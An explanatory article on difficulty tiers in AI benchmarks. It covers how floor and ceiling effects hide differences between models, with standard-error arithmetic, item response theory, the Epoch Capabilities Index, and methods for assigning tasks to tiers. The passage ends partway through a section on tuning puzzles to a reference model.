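# Difficulty Tiers in AI Benchmarks, and How Floor and Ceiling Effects Hide Differences Between Models

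## Benchmark scores, difficulty tiers, and floor and ceiling effects

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Researchers give the same tasks to several models and compare the scores. When nearly every model fails a test, or nearly every model passes it, the scores bunch together and give little indication of which model is better. Psychologists call the first case a floor effect and the second a ceiling effect, and they encountered both in intelligence tests long before anyone tested a language model. Many benchmarks therefore sort their tasks into levels, with names such as basic, intermediate and advanced. Benchmark designers hope that tasks at several levels of difficulty will reveal differences between models that these effects would otherwise hide.

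### From single attempts to a score

A benchmark is made up of items, each a single task or question, such as a mathematics problem with a numerical answer or a bug to fix in a piece of software. A model makes one or more attempts at each item, and a marking rule, often a program that compares the answer with a stored key, counts each attempt as a success or a failure. The pass rate is the share of attempts that succeed, so a model that solves a puzzle in three attempts out of ten has a pass rate of 30 percent on that puzzle. A pass rate can also describe a whole set of items, and a benchmark's headline score is usually the average pass rate over all its items.

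That average would come out a little differently with another set of items, even if the model stayed the same. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. Researchers want the model's pass rate over the whole pool, and the benchmark gives them an estimate of it. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in that estimate. For items marked right or wrong, with one attempt each, the formula is

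√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the observed pass rate and n the number of items. Suppose a model solves 70 items out of 100. Then the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/100) = 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points. The usual 95 percent interval stretches 1.96 standard errors each way, so from about 61 to 79 percent, and a rival model that solves 74 items has not proved much. Four times as many items would halve the error. In an illustration with invented scores, Miller gives a standard error of 0.7 points for a mathematics test of 5,000 questions and about 3 points for a coding test of 164.

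Chance affects scores on large benchmarks too. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, reports that a 2-point gap on a benchmark of a few thousand items is often within the noise. It also re-analyses a public comparison of several models and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant after adjusting for the number of comparisons.

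The simple formula can understate or overstate the uncertainty in a score. A model's results on questions about the same passage tend to be correlated, and on one reading test Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. Ten attempts at one item are also not equivalent to ten items, because extra attempts reduce only the part of the error that comes from a model's own variation between attempts. In one of Miller's examples, where difficulty is evenly spread, a second attempt at every item cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds. Comparing two models item by item can be more precise than their separate standard errors suggest, because an item that is hard for one is often hard for the other. The formula also fails when there are few items, as *Don't Use the CLT in LLM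 Evals* (2025) argues for tests with fewer than a few hundred. For example, a model that fails all 20 items of a test gets a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the result is certain.

### Floors and ceilings

A floor effect occurs when nearly all scores are at or near the lowest possible value, so measurable differences between models are lost. A ceiling effect is the same loss at or near the highest attainable value.

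A standard example of a floor effect is giving an adult IQ test to preschool children. Some four-year-olds reason much better than others, but few can answer the adult items, so most score near the bottom of the scale, which is 40 on many IQ tests. A test with items for young children would show the differences between them. The floor effect comes from a mismatch between the test and the people taking it, so the adult test can still be a good test for adults.

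Zhu and Gonzalez (2017), in *Modeling Floor Effects in Standardized Vocabulary Test Scores*, point out that two pupils can both score zero and still differ in ability. Their data came from 252 preschool children from low-income Mexican-American families, who took English vocabulary tests before and after a trial of a reading programme. So many scores were at the low end that it was hard to tell whether the children in the programme had gained more than the others. A floor effect can therefore hide progress as well as differences between test-takers, including a new model's progress over its predecessor. *Cognitive and behavioral clinical outcome assessments in children*, a paper on children with severe epilepsies, reports that a child with a developmental age of two may get the minimum score on several parts of the Wechsler intelligence tests whether the child's true level corresponds to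 an IQ of 20 or 50.

Floor effects sometimes come from the scoring scale rather than the test items. *Improving IQ measurement in intellectual disabilities using true deviation from population norms* (Sansone, Schneider and colleagues, 2014) describes earlier work on 217 children with fragile X syndrome, an inherited cause of intellectual disability. On the arithmetic part of a Wechsler test, 94 percent of the boys had the lowest score the scale allowed. The children's raw scores still varied, but the published scale stopped three standard deviations below the average. The researchers recovered much of the lost variation by measuring how far each raw score fell below the average for the child's age. This method can't separate AI models whose raw scores on a benchmark are all zero.

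Rosen's *What is Above-Grade-Level Testing?* illustrates the ceiling effect with ten adults in a room whose ceiling is four feet high. They all have to crouch, so an observer learns only that each of them is taller than four feet. Gifted children who take the normal test for their school year are in the same position. The psychologist Leta Hollingworth avoided this problem by giving such children college-level tests, including one used for entrance to Columbia University, according to the Davidson Institute's *Discovering Highly Gifted Students*. In the early 1970s, Julian Stanley of Johns Hopkins University began doing something similar on a larger scale, giving college entrance exams to pupils of twelve or thirteen. The idea behind an "advanced" tier in an AI benchmark is much the same.

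The floor and ceiling of a benchmark don't have to be 0 and 100 percent. On a multiple-choice test, the floor is the guessing rate, the share of items a test-taker gets right by picking answers at random. With four options, that is 25 percent. On 100 such items the standard error is 4.3 points, so a model that knows nothing can easily score 21 or 29 percent. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) quotes an average of 34.5 percent for people without specialist knowledge on MMLU, a widely used four-option exam in 57 subjects. That is less than 10 points above the guessing rate, so it doesn't mean they know a third of the material. The leading models now routinely exceed 90 percent on MMLU, and *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) describes the test as no longer able to separate them, a condition known as saturation.

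Wrong answer keys can lower a benchmark's ceiling. For *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, researchers rechecked every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered "correctly". They found two wrong keys in a high-school exam with 25 multiple-choice questions. A model that answered every question correctly would have scored 23 out of 25, or 92 percent, against the original keys. Scores alone cannot distinguish a flawed question from a very hard one, because almost every model is marked wrong on both.

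The damage can be much larger on difficult material. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 2,500 items of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions from many academic fields. They approved 668 items unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Eight models scored on average 7 to 10 points higher on the corrected benchmark, and 30 to 40 points higher on the items whose wording or answer had been wrong. The real ceiling of the original exam was therefore below 100 percent, but its exact level is unknown because 689 items remain unresolved.

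### Three imaginary models

In this invented example, models A, B and C differ greatly in ability, and each takes three 100-item tests.

| Model | Very hard test | Middling test | Very easy test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 25% | 97% |
| B | 1% | 50% | 98% |
| C | 2% | 75% | 99% |

On the middling test the models are 25 points apart, several times the chance error. On the other two a single item separates each model from the next, and one lucky or unlucky attempt could change the order. A model whose true pass rate on the very hard items is 2 percent will fail all 100 of them about 13 percent of the time. Anyone who saw only the outer columns could reasonably conclude that the three models are about equally good. (Why the ends of the scale lose so much precision is a matter of some simple mathematics.)

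Pooling the two outer tests does not help. Over the 200 items, A scores 48.5 percent, B 49.5 and C 50.5. On nearly every item, either all three models fail or all three pass, so the floor and ceiling effects remain even though the averages sit in the middle of the scale. A milder form of this problem seems to be common. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) describes how a benchmark weighted towards easy questions can make two models look almost tied when they differ clearly on harder ones. Such mismatches were widespread in its analysis of 25 popular benchmarks.

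The first column of the table has a real counterpart in *NOLLI*, where Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) gave English and Korean puzzles to 15 models. Three of the models averaged 0.9, 1.5 and 2.0 percent. The researchers used a 3 percent cut-off to exclude these three when they analyzed how much each model's results differed between the two languages. This was sensible because a model that solves almost nothing in either language will show almost no gap, however unequal its grasp of the two.

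### What a tier is for

A difficulty tier is a named group of items meant to be of similar difficulty. What designers want from a set of tiers is easy to state in terms of the imaginary models: wherever a model stands, weak, middling or strong, at least one tier should work for it as the middling test does for A, B and C. The puzzle benchmark of Choi and colleagues makes this aim explicit. Its Easy, Medium and Hard tiers have target pass rates of about 75, 50 and 25 percent for one chosen model, well away from both ends. (Other benchmarks assign their tiers in other ways, often by human judgment.)

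Two earlier schemes served as templates. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) labelled 12,500 competition problems from level 1 to level 5, following the ratings of Art of Problem Solving, a community for competition mathematics. Mialon and colleagues sorted the 466 questions in GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, into three levels by roughly how many steps and tools a person needed to find the answer.

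*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) shows how a harder tier can reveal differences between models that an easier one hides. The first tier had 52 mechanics problems, each on a single topic. Of the 13 models tested, eleven solved between 45 and 52, including four with a perfect score. Because the best models had passed the researchers' own limit of 80 percent, the researchers built a second tier of 25 problems that combine kinds of behaviour textbook shortcuts treat separately, such as the elastic and permanent bending of a beam. On this tier, 14 models ranged from 0 to 25 correct. Sonnet 5 solved 13 and Opus 4.8 solved 19, although both had been among the top eleven on the first tier. The second tier had floor and ceiling effects too, as two models solved nothing and seven solved between 22 and 25, which is too close for a ranking on so few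 problems.

Whether this counts as a floor or ceiling effect depends partly on convention. Zhu and Gonzalez mention a rule from orthopaedic research, where a floor effect exists if at least 15 percent of participants have the lowest possible score. If the same threshold is also used for the highest possible score, the first tier of mechanics problems has a ceiling effect (4 of 13 models, or 31 percent), but the second tier falls just short of a floor effect (2 of 14, or 14 percent). One more model with the lowest possible score would have given the second tier a floor effect. A fixed percentage means less in a benchmark study than in a patient study, because a patient sample represents some population of patients, while the models tested are whichever ones the researchers chose to run.

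Difficulty tiers have two uses that are easy to confuse. In the first, researchers run every task and report a score for each level. Hendrycks and colleagues tested models that scored 3.0 to 6.9 percent on MATH overall but up to 15 percent on the easiest level. Mialon and colleagues found that GPT-4 with tools scored at most 30 percent on GAIA's easiest level and zero on the hardest. The labels stay fixed as models improve. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a comparison of AI agents, the best result on GAIA's public questions was 64.8 percent across all levels, so the level most useful for comparing models is unlikely to be the one that was most useful in 2023.

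The second use is to decide which tasks to run at all. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses only the 1,324 hardest of the 5,000 test questions in MATH for its *MATH Level 5* evaluation, because the models of the time had not yet saturated them and the rest would have added cost but little information. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) kept only Hard problems in its final benchmark because the Easy and Medium ones did too little to separate models in early trials. Keeping only hard tasks is efficient for comparing the strongest models, but it leaves the benchmark with a single useful range again. Weaker models, including older ones that might have served as a baseline for progress, may then score at the floor.

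## Why scores near 0 and 100 percent separate models poorly

Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, can be used to calculate how much precision a test loses near its floor and ceiling. It places test-takers' ability and item difficulty on a single scale.

### Ability, difficulty and the chance of success

The theory rests on a strong simplification. As ETS, an American testing organisation, explains, the chance that a test-taker answers an item correctly depends on only one characteristic of the test-taker, which psychologists call ability. In the one-parameter model, the simplest of the family, that chance is

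p = σ(θ − b)

where θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). This function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The test-takers here are AI models.

When a model's ability equals an item's difficulty, its chance of success is 50 percent. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73 percent, and at two, three and four units higher it is 88, 95 and 98 percent. So the first unit of extra ability adds 23 points and the fourth adds only 3. Gains are also small at the bottom of the scale. A model four units below an item's difficulty has a 2 percent chance of solving it, and another unit of ability would raise that to 5 percent.

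Researchers can't observe abilities or difficulties directly, but they can estimate both together from a record of which models passed which items. The prediction depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so the zero point is a convention, and adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged.

The one-parameter model treats all items as equally good at telling strong models from weak ones. The two-parameter model gives each item a discrimination, a, as well as a difficulty:

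p = σ(a(θ − b))

Discrimination sets how steeply the chance of success rises around the item's difficulty. A model whose ability is one unit above the difficulty has a 73 percent chance of success when discrimination is 1, and an 88 percent chance when it is 2. An item with a discrimination near zero is almost useless because strong and weak models pass it about equally often.

Real items do differ in discrimination. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed the answers of up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Tests ruled out equal discrimination on all eight, and the estimated discriminations varied about tenfold within each benchmark. Adding parameters for lucky guesses and for slips by able models brought little or no improvement. The one-parameter model, which assumes equal discrimination, is therefore an idealisation.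 The worked examples below use it because the arithmetic is simple, and precision falls at both ends of the scale whether or not discrimination varies.

### Two strong models on an easy test and a hard test

Suppose two strong models, with abilities of 3 and 4, each take two 100-item tests. The items have a difficulty of 0 on the first test and 3.5 on the second.

| | Items of difficulty 0 | Items of difficulty 3.5 |
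|---|---|---|
| Expected score of the weaker model | 95.3% | 37.8% |
| Expected score of the stronger model | 98.2% | 62.2% |
| Gap | 2.9 points | 24.5 points |
| Standard error of the gap | 2.5 points | 6.9 points |
| Gap divided by its standard error | 1.2 | 3.6 |

The standard error of the gap combines the chance errors of the two scores. On the easy test these are 2.1 and 1.3 points, so the standard error of the gap is √(2.1² + 1.3²), or about 2.5 points. The gap is 1.2 standard errors, well short of the 1.96 researchers usually require. If the two models took the easy test many times, the weaker one would match or beat the stronger about one time in six. On the hard test that would happen less than one time in a thousand.

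Both columns show the same models and the same number of items. A researcher would need more than 900 easy items to separate the models as clearly as the 100 hard ones do. The same arithmetic applies at the floor, where two weak models with abilities of −4 and −3 would score 1.8 and 4.7 percent on the items of difficulty 0. These scores are also 2.9 points apart and hard to separate.

### Why a smaller error in the score can mean a larger error in ability

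Scores near 0 and 100 percent separate models poorly, even though their small standard errors make them look more precise. The standard error of a score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the proportion of items passed and n is the number of items. It is largest at 50 percent and shrinks towards both ends. On 100 items, it is 5 points for a model that passes half of them and only 1.4 points for a model that passes 98 percent.

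The error bar describes the score correctly, but comparing abilities requires converting points into units of ability. Near the ceiling, each point represents a much larger difference in ability than it does near the middle of the scale. The table shows the conversion for a test of 100 items of difficulty 0.

| Ability | Expected score | Standard error of the score | Points gained per unit of ability | Standard error of ability |
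|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 5.0 points | 25.0 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 4.4 points | 19.7 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 3.2 points | 10.5 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 2.1 points | 4.5 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 1.3 points | 1.8 | 0.75 |

The fourth column gives the slope of the curve at each ability. From the top row to the bottom, the error in the score falls by a factor of almost 4, but the slope falls by a factor of 14. The error in ability nearly quadruples because it equals the error in the score divided by the slope.

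A short derivation shows why this always happens. The number of correct answers has a variance equal to the sum of p(1 − p) over all the items. The slope of the logistic function also happens to be p(1 − p), so the expected number of correct answers rises with ability at a rate equal to the same sum. Dividing the chance error by the slope turns it into an error in ability:

standard error of ability ≈ √(Σp(1 − p)) / Σp(1 − p) = 1/√(Σp(1 − p))

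The sum Σp(1 − p) is the information the test provides at that ability. An item contributes most, 0.25, when the model has an even chance of passing it. It contributes 0.0475 when the model's chance is 95 or 5 percent, and almost nothing when success or failure is practically certain. This is why pooling a very hard test with a very easy one did not help separate the three imaginary models in the previous section.

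In the two-parameter model, each item contributes a²p(1 − p) of information, where a is the item's discrimination and p is the model's probability of answering correctly. When a model's ability matches the item's difficulty, an item with a discrimination of 2 provides four times as much information as an item with a discrimination of 1. For a model three units above that difficulty, it provides less than a quarter as much, because its steeper curve has already flattened out. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) describes a related pattern in HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. Information was highest for items whose difficulty was close to the model's ability, and far from that point higher discrimination made only a modest difference.

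*Standard Errors and Reliabilities*, a note on the one-parameter (Rasch) model, points out that when a score is zero or perfect, the standard error of the score is zero but the standard error of the ability estimate is infinite. A perfect score on the 100 easy items is still evidence against a low ability, since a model with an ability below about 3.5 would achieve it less than 5 percent of the time. But the score can't distinguish an ability of 6 from an ability of 60.

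### What tiers gain and what they cost

The designer of a 100-item benchmark could give every item a difficulty of 0, or build three tiers with 34 items at −3, 33 at 0 and 33 at 3. The information formula gives the standard error of ability for each design.

| Ability | All 100 items at difficulty 0 | Three tiers at −3, 0 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 1.5 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
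| 3 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 1.23 | 0.52 |

The tiered test's precision is about the same for all abilities from −3 to 3. In the middle of that range, its error is larger than the single-difficulty test's because two thirds of its items are too easy or too hard to be of much use. The tiered test is better only for abilities below roughly −2 or above roughly 2.

Designers can recover the lost precision by adding items. The tiered test would need about 220 items instead of 100 to match the single-difficulty test's precision at ability 0, and the single-difficulty test would also need about 220 to match the tiered test's precision at ability 3.

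A tiered test helps because it includes items of suitable difficulty, and sorting them into tiers adds no information by itself. At ability 3, about 84 percent of the test's information comes from its 33 hardest items, and this would be true without the tier labels. A researcher who only wants to compare models of roughly known ability would do better to put all the items near that ability, which adaptive tests try to do separately for each model. Tiers make more sense when the models vary widely or when the benchmark has to last for several generations of models. Even then, the error grows for models beyond the test's range, reaching 0.52 at ability 5, two units above the hardest tier.

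### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Researchers can apply the same curve to whole benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from 41 benchmarks into a single scale of general capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* because a single benchmark covers only a limited range of difficulty. They note that the first GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much more capable. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both score almost perfectly on WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning.

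The formula for the expected score of model m on benchmark b is

score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is its slope. A statistical procedure estimates all three from the known scores, and the models that have taken several benchmarks link the easy ones to the hard ones. Epoch AI then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an index of 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

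The slope reflects the same trade-off as the choice between one difficulty and three tiers. A benchmark whose tasks vary widely in difficulty has a shallow slope, because models pass its tasks gradually as they improve. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two equally difficult benchmarks, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. A model has to gain about 35 index points to go from an expected score of 20 percent to 80 percent on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore produces larger score differences between models of similar capability, but over a narrower range of capability.

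How precisely a score estimates the index depends on where the score falls on the curve. In one simplified calculation with Epoch AI's public code, a score of 50 percent on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest level, corresponds to an index of 161.6, plus or minus 0.75. A score of 95 percent corresponds to 176, plus or minus 4. The calculation assumes that scores scatter by the same amount all along the curve. It was presented as a toy model, with caveats that the exact curves should not be trusted and that real scores tend to scatter less near the ends.

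That assumption strongly affects the result. In its estimates, Epoch AI lets the expected scatter shrink in proportion to √(p(1 − p)), much like the standard error of an ordinary test score. The error at 95 percent would then be about 2.3 times the error at 50 percent, instead of more than five times, and the margin of 4 points would become about 1.7. Precision falls near the ceiling under either assumption, but the toy model probably exaggerates the loss.

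Scores near the floor also make it hard to estimate a benchmark's difficulty. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them and most of the scores lie on the flat part of the curve. To guard against a related problem with models, Epoch AI includes a model in the index only if at least four of its scores fall between 10 and 90 percent.

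### How well popular benchmarks separate the top models

Older benchmarks do badly by this standard. *Lost in Benchmarks* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the answers of 12 language models to analyse 41,871 items from 11 popular benchmarks, including MMLU and MATH. The difficulty of the hardest items rarely exceeded 1.0, while the best models had abilities well above 3.0. In the one-parameter model, a test-taker two units above an item passes it 88 percent of the time, so even the hardest items were easy for the best models. That percentage is only a guide, because the paper used a four-parameter version. The strongest models it tested, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5, date from 2024, and newer models are even further above the difficulty of these items.

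The researchers then tested whether choosing better items would help. They ranked the models by score and compared the result with a ranking based on human preferences, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. Among the strong models, tau was only 0.24 with the full set of items but 0.90 with 1,000 items selected for high information. When the ranking also included weak models, the improvement was much smaller, from 0.64 to 0.69, because almost any set of items separates weak models from strong ones.

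Choosing items by discrimination alone gave all the strong models the same score. Those items sharply separated strong models from weak ones, but were too easy to separate the strong models from each other. The experiment included only a handful of strong models, so the value of 0.90 could easily be lower with a different group. It also treated human preference as the correct ranking, which is debatable for tests of mathematics or science.

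A benchmark can be hard and still measure the top models poorly. Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, gave 29 models the text-only multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Of the 513 questions, 85 were not solved by any model, and the average pass rate on the other 428 was 17 percent. Yet information, a measure of how precisely the questions estimate a model's ability, peaked at an ability of −0.35, where most of the models were, and dropped sharply above 0, where only the two or three strongest were.

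This may be partly because difficult questions don't always discriminate well. The engineering questions were the hardest, but their median discrimination was 0.77, compared with 2.63 for computer science. Information grows with the square of discrimination, so a typical computer science question provides about 12 times as much information as a typical engineering question when each is given to models whose ability matches its difficulty. An "advanced" tier full of weakly discriminating questions would add less precision at the top than its difficulty suggests.

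The exact numbers in this study are uncertain. The location of the peak shifted when the researchers started the estimation from different random values, and 29 models are very few for estimating two parameters for each of 428 questions. The two-parameter model also has no parameter for guessing, although some questions had only two options. The questions make up about a fifth of the exam, so the result may not hold for the rest.

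Combining benchmarks can make estimates more precise for the most capable models than for the least capable. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which constructs a price index for AI services, combines many benchmarks into one capability scale. The median standard error fell from 0.187 in the least capable fifth of models to 0.084 in the most capable fifth, although saturation had been expected to make the estimates least precise for the most capable models. Laboratories and leaderboards test leading models on more benchmarks, and the extra scores more than made up for the loss of precision on any one of them. Few people still test older and weaker models, so their positions were the least certain.

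### The objection that these scales have no natural units

Critics of capability scales object that an ability of 4 is not a measurement in the sense that a length of 4 metres is. A metre is the same length anywhere on a ruler, but nobody has shown that the step from 1 to 2 on an ability scale represents as much ability as the step from 3 to 4. Raw scores have the same weakness, because a rise from 40 to 50 percent can take a small or a large improvement, depending on how many items the designers placed at that difficulty.

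Item response theory accounts for difficulty, but the distances it gives between models depend on the choice of the logistic function. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0 and 100 percent, which predicted benchmark scores about as well but implies quite different distances. On the logistic curve, a rise from 50 to 73 percent on a benchmark is the same gain in capability as a rise from 88 to 95 percent. On the straight line, the first gain is more than three times as large as the second.

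Researchers can even stretch the ability scale without changing any predictions. Suppose three successive models have abilities of 1, 2 and 3, which looks like steady progress. If researchers replace every ability θ with e^θ and every difficulty b with e^b, and rewrite the formula to match, the same models have abilities of 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, which looks like rapid acceleration. Both versions give the same chance of success on every item, so no test result could be evidence for one over the other.

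Psychometricians have known for decades that the ability scale can be transformed. Lord (1974), in *The 'Ability' Scale in Item Characteristic Curve Theory*, found in six data sets that harder items tended to have higher discriminations, and that a suitable transformation of the ability scale removed the correlation.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* is more optimistic about the units. It says that the index's absolute values are meaningless but that its scale is linear. In theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should therefore be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, and a steeper trend should indicate faster progress. The *FAQ* also says that when the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon measured by the AI evaluation organisation METR. A time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, that a model is predicted to complete at a stated success rate.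 At that rate, steady growth on the index corresponds to exponential growth in time horizon, and the benchmark scores don't determine which of the two should be called capability.

A partial defence is that the unit of ability has a concrete meaning in the one-parameter model, where each unit multiplies the odds of success on every item by about 2.7. But this holds only if all items discriminate equally, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ruled that out on all eight of their benchmarks. Even with ideal items, the unit would describe the odds of answering test questions correctly, not how those odds relate to general skill in mathematics or programming.

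Claims that one model is "twice as capable" as another therefore have no firm basis, and neither do most claims about the rate of progress. An abrupt change of pace is harder to dismiss, because smoothly stretching the scale multiplies the slopes just before and just after the change by the same factor. Ho and colleagues estimate that the leading models improved by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. However, a sudden change is hard to distinguish from a gradual one in noisy data. In simulations with no acceleration, their method falsely detected it 38 percent of the time on average.

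The objection doesn't undermine the case against scores near 0 and 100 percent, because that case doesn't depend on the scale's units. The weaker of the two strong models in the first example will still match or beat the stronger about one time in six on the easy test, whatever numbers researchers assign to them. Comparisons between test designs don't depend on the units either, as long as they concern the same models. For a model at ability 3, the three-tier test is more precise than the single-difficulty test on any version of the scale. The claim that the single-difficulty test is less precise at ability 3 than at ability 0 is weaker, because it compares units at two different places on the scale.

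Stretching a scale also leaves the order of the models unchanged, but changing how much each item counts can alter it. An average score gives every item the same weight, while the two-parameter model gives more weight to items with high discrimination. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) found that the two methods disagreed more about the ranking when discriminations varied more within a benchmark. In the study of Humanity's Last Exam, Sharma and colleagues found that rankings also differed between subject areas by more than a single underlying ability would predict.

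## How tasks are assigned to difficulty tiers

A difficulty tier is only useful if its items are about as hard as its name implies. Designers can judge how hard a task is in several ways, which often give different results. *Four Quadrants of Difficulty* (2026) sorts evidence of difficulty by whether it comes from people or from models, and by whether it concerns the text alone or the task a model performs on it. The table lists the main methods.

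| Method | What sets a task's level | What designers need |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | Raters' opinion of how hard the task is, or of the training it takes | A few raters |
| Human completion time | How long skilled people take | People to do the task or estimate the time |
| Structural size | Something countable, such as the size of a grid | Only the task itself |
| Reference model | The pass rate of one chosen model | Many runs of one model |
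| Panel of models | Which of several models solve it | Runs of every model on the panel |
| Demand rubrics | Written descriptions of what each level requires | A person or model to apply them |
| Fitted difficulty | An estimate from item response theory | Results from many models on the same items |

Designers can use judgement, time, size or rubrics to assign a task to a tier before any model attempts it. The other methods measure how hard tasks are for models, but the resulting tiers depend on which models the designers ran.

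### Human ratings

*AraLingBench* (Zbib, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025) compared human difficulty ratings with model scores. Five linguists wrote 150 multiple-choice questions on Arabic spelling, grammar, word structure, sentence structure and reading comprehension. Three annotators rated each question easy, medium or hard, and the majority rating set its tier, which gave 50 Easy, 74 Medium and 26 Hard questions. Across 35 models, median accuracy was 58 percent on Easy, 50 percent on Medium and 54 percent on Hard.

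The rise from Medium to Hard is too small to mean much, because one model's score on 26 items has a standard error of about 10 points. Qwen3-8B-Base, a small open model, rose from 50 percent on Medium to 73 percent on Hard. That gap is about 2.2 standard errors, but among 35 models, one gap of that size could easily occur by chance. The main problem with the labels is that accuracy did not clearly fall on the Hard questions.

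This was a demanding test of human ratings because native speakers had already screened out questions they found too easy, so the three tiers covered a narrow range of difficulty. The models were also fairly small, with at most 70 billion parameters. The best model's score did follow the labels to some extent, falling from about 76 percent on Easy to 69 percent on Hard.

A set of 406 questions on Indian financial regulation gave a similar result. Its annotators labelled each question easy, medium or hard by the number of reasoning steps it required. According to *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), only 3 of 12 models became less accurate both from easy to medium and from medium to hard. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the sharpest fall, from 83.1 to 68.8 percent. Since only 64 questions were hard, chance could have hidden a small real decline in some of the other nine models, but if the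 labels worked well, more than a quarter of the models should have shown the pattern.

Human ratings did much better in competition mathematics. Epoch AI combined two scales, one from Art of Problem Solving and one by Evan Chen, who coaches the US team for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The combined ratings run from 2 to 9 and cover the IMO and two American contests, the AIME and the harder USAMO.

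| Human rating | Problems | Results in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–5 | AIME questions 1–13 | Several models above 95% at every rating |
| 6 | AIME questions 14–15 | Best model, GPT-5, at 69% |
| 7 | Easiest USAMO and IMO problems | Every problem solved at least once, but not reliably |
| 8 | Harder USAMO and IMO problems | Both IMO problems solved by the experimental models that reached gold-medal level |
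| 9 | Hardest USAMO and IMO problems | No problem solved |

The problems were harder for models in roughly the same order as for people. The evidence is limited at the higher ratings, with four problems rated 6, five rated 7, four rated 8 and two rated 9. Epoch AI therefore gave a public version of Google's Deep Think two more IMO problems, rated 8 and 9, and it failed both in all ten attempts. That supports the rating of 9 but makes the result at 8 less clear. The scores are from 2025, so they are evidence about the ratings but do not show what current models can solve.

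The difference between the two subjects probably has a lot to do with their range of difficulty. The mathematics ratings run from the opening questions of a school contest to the hardest olympiad problems, and a rater would have to be badly wrong to confuse the two. The Arabic annotators had to make finer distinctions among questions that had all passed the same screening.

### How people perform

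Designers can also measure how people do on a task instead of asking how hard it looks. *The Shared Word* (2026) groups 200 Dutch word puzzles by how many of three human judgements were correct. Aya Expanse 32B, an open model, solved 18 percent of the 43 puzzles where all three judgements were wrong and 47 percent of those where all three were right. The pattern was less regular for some smaller models. GPT-5.6 Sol, a far stronger model, solved 72.5 percent of the same 43 puzzles, and the researchers who inspected these puzzles found no single explanation. Three judgements are also a rough measure, because if 30 percent of people can solve a puzzle, three people chosen at random will all fail about a third of the time.

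Some tasks are easy for people but very hard for models. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on puzzles in which the solver must find words that follow spelling rules. More than 80 percent of human solvers found "loll" and "illicit", while the models missed each word 98 percent of the time. If tiers were based on human success, both words would be in an easy tier.

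METR bases its time horizons on completion time, which has the advantage of a natural unit. But a long task isn't necessarily a hard one. Ten simple additions take about ten times as long as one but require no more skill. A model that gets each addition right 95 percent of the time will get all ten right only about 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) calls this amalgamation and warns that it leads researchers to underestimate a model's abilities.

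### Tuning puzzles to one reference model

Choi and colleagues chose Gemini 3 Flash as the reference model for their NOLLI puzzles because it reasons fairly well and is cheap enough to run many times.

A program generates the puzzles, and its settings control their difficulty. For Sudoku, the main setting is the number of digits already on the grid. The researchers pick a setting, generate 100 puzzles and run Gemini 3 Flash on them. The target pass rates for the three tiers are 75, 50 and 25 percent. If the result is more than 10 percentage points off target, they change the setting and try again. Neighbouring tiers must also be at least 10 points apart. For Sudoku, they settled on 41, 38 and 33 given digits, and Gemini 3 Flash solved 81, 52 and 23 percent of the English puzzles.

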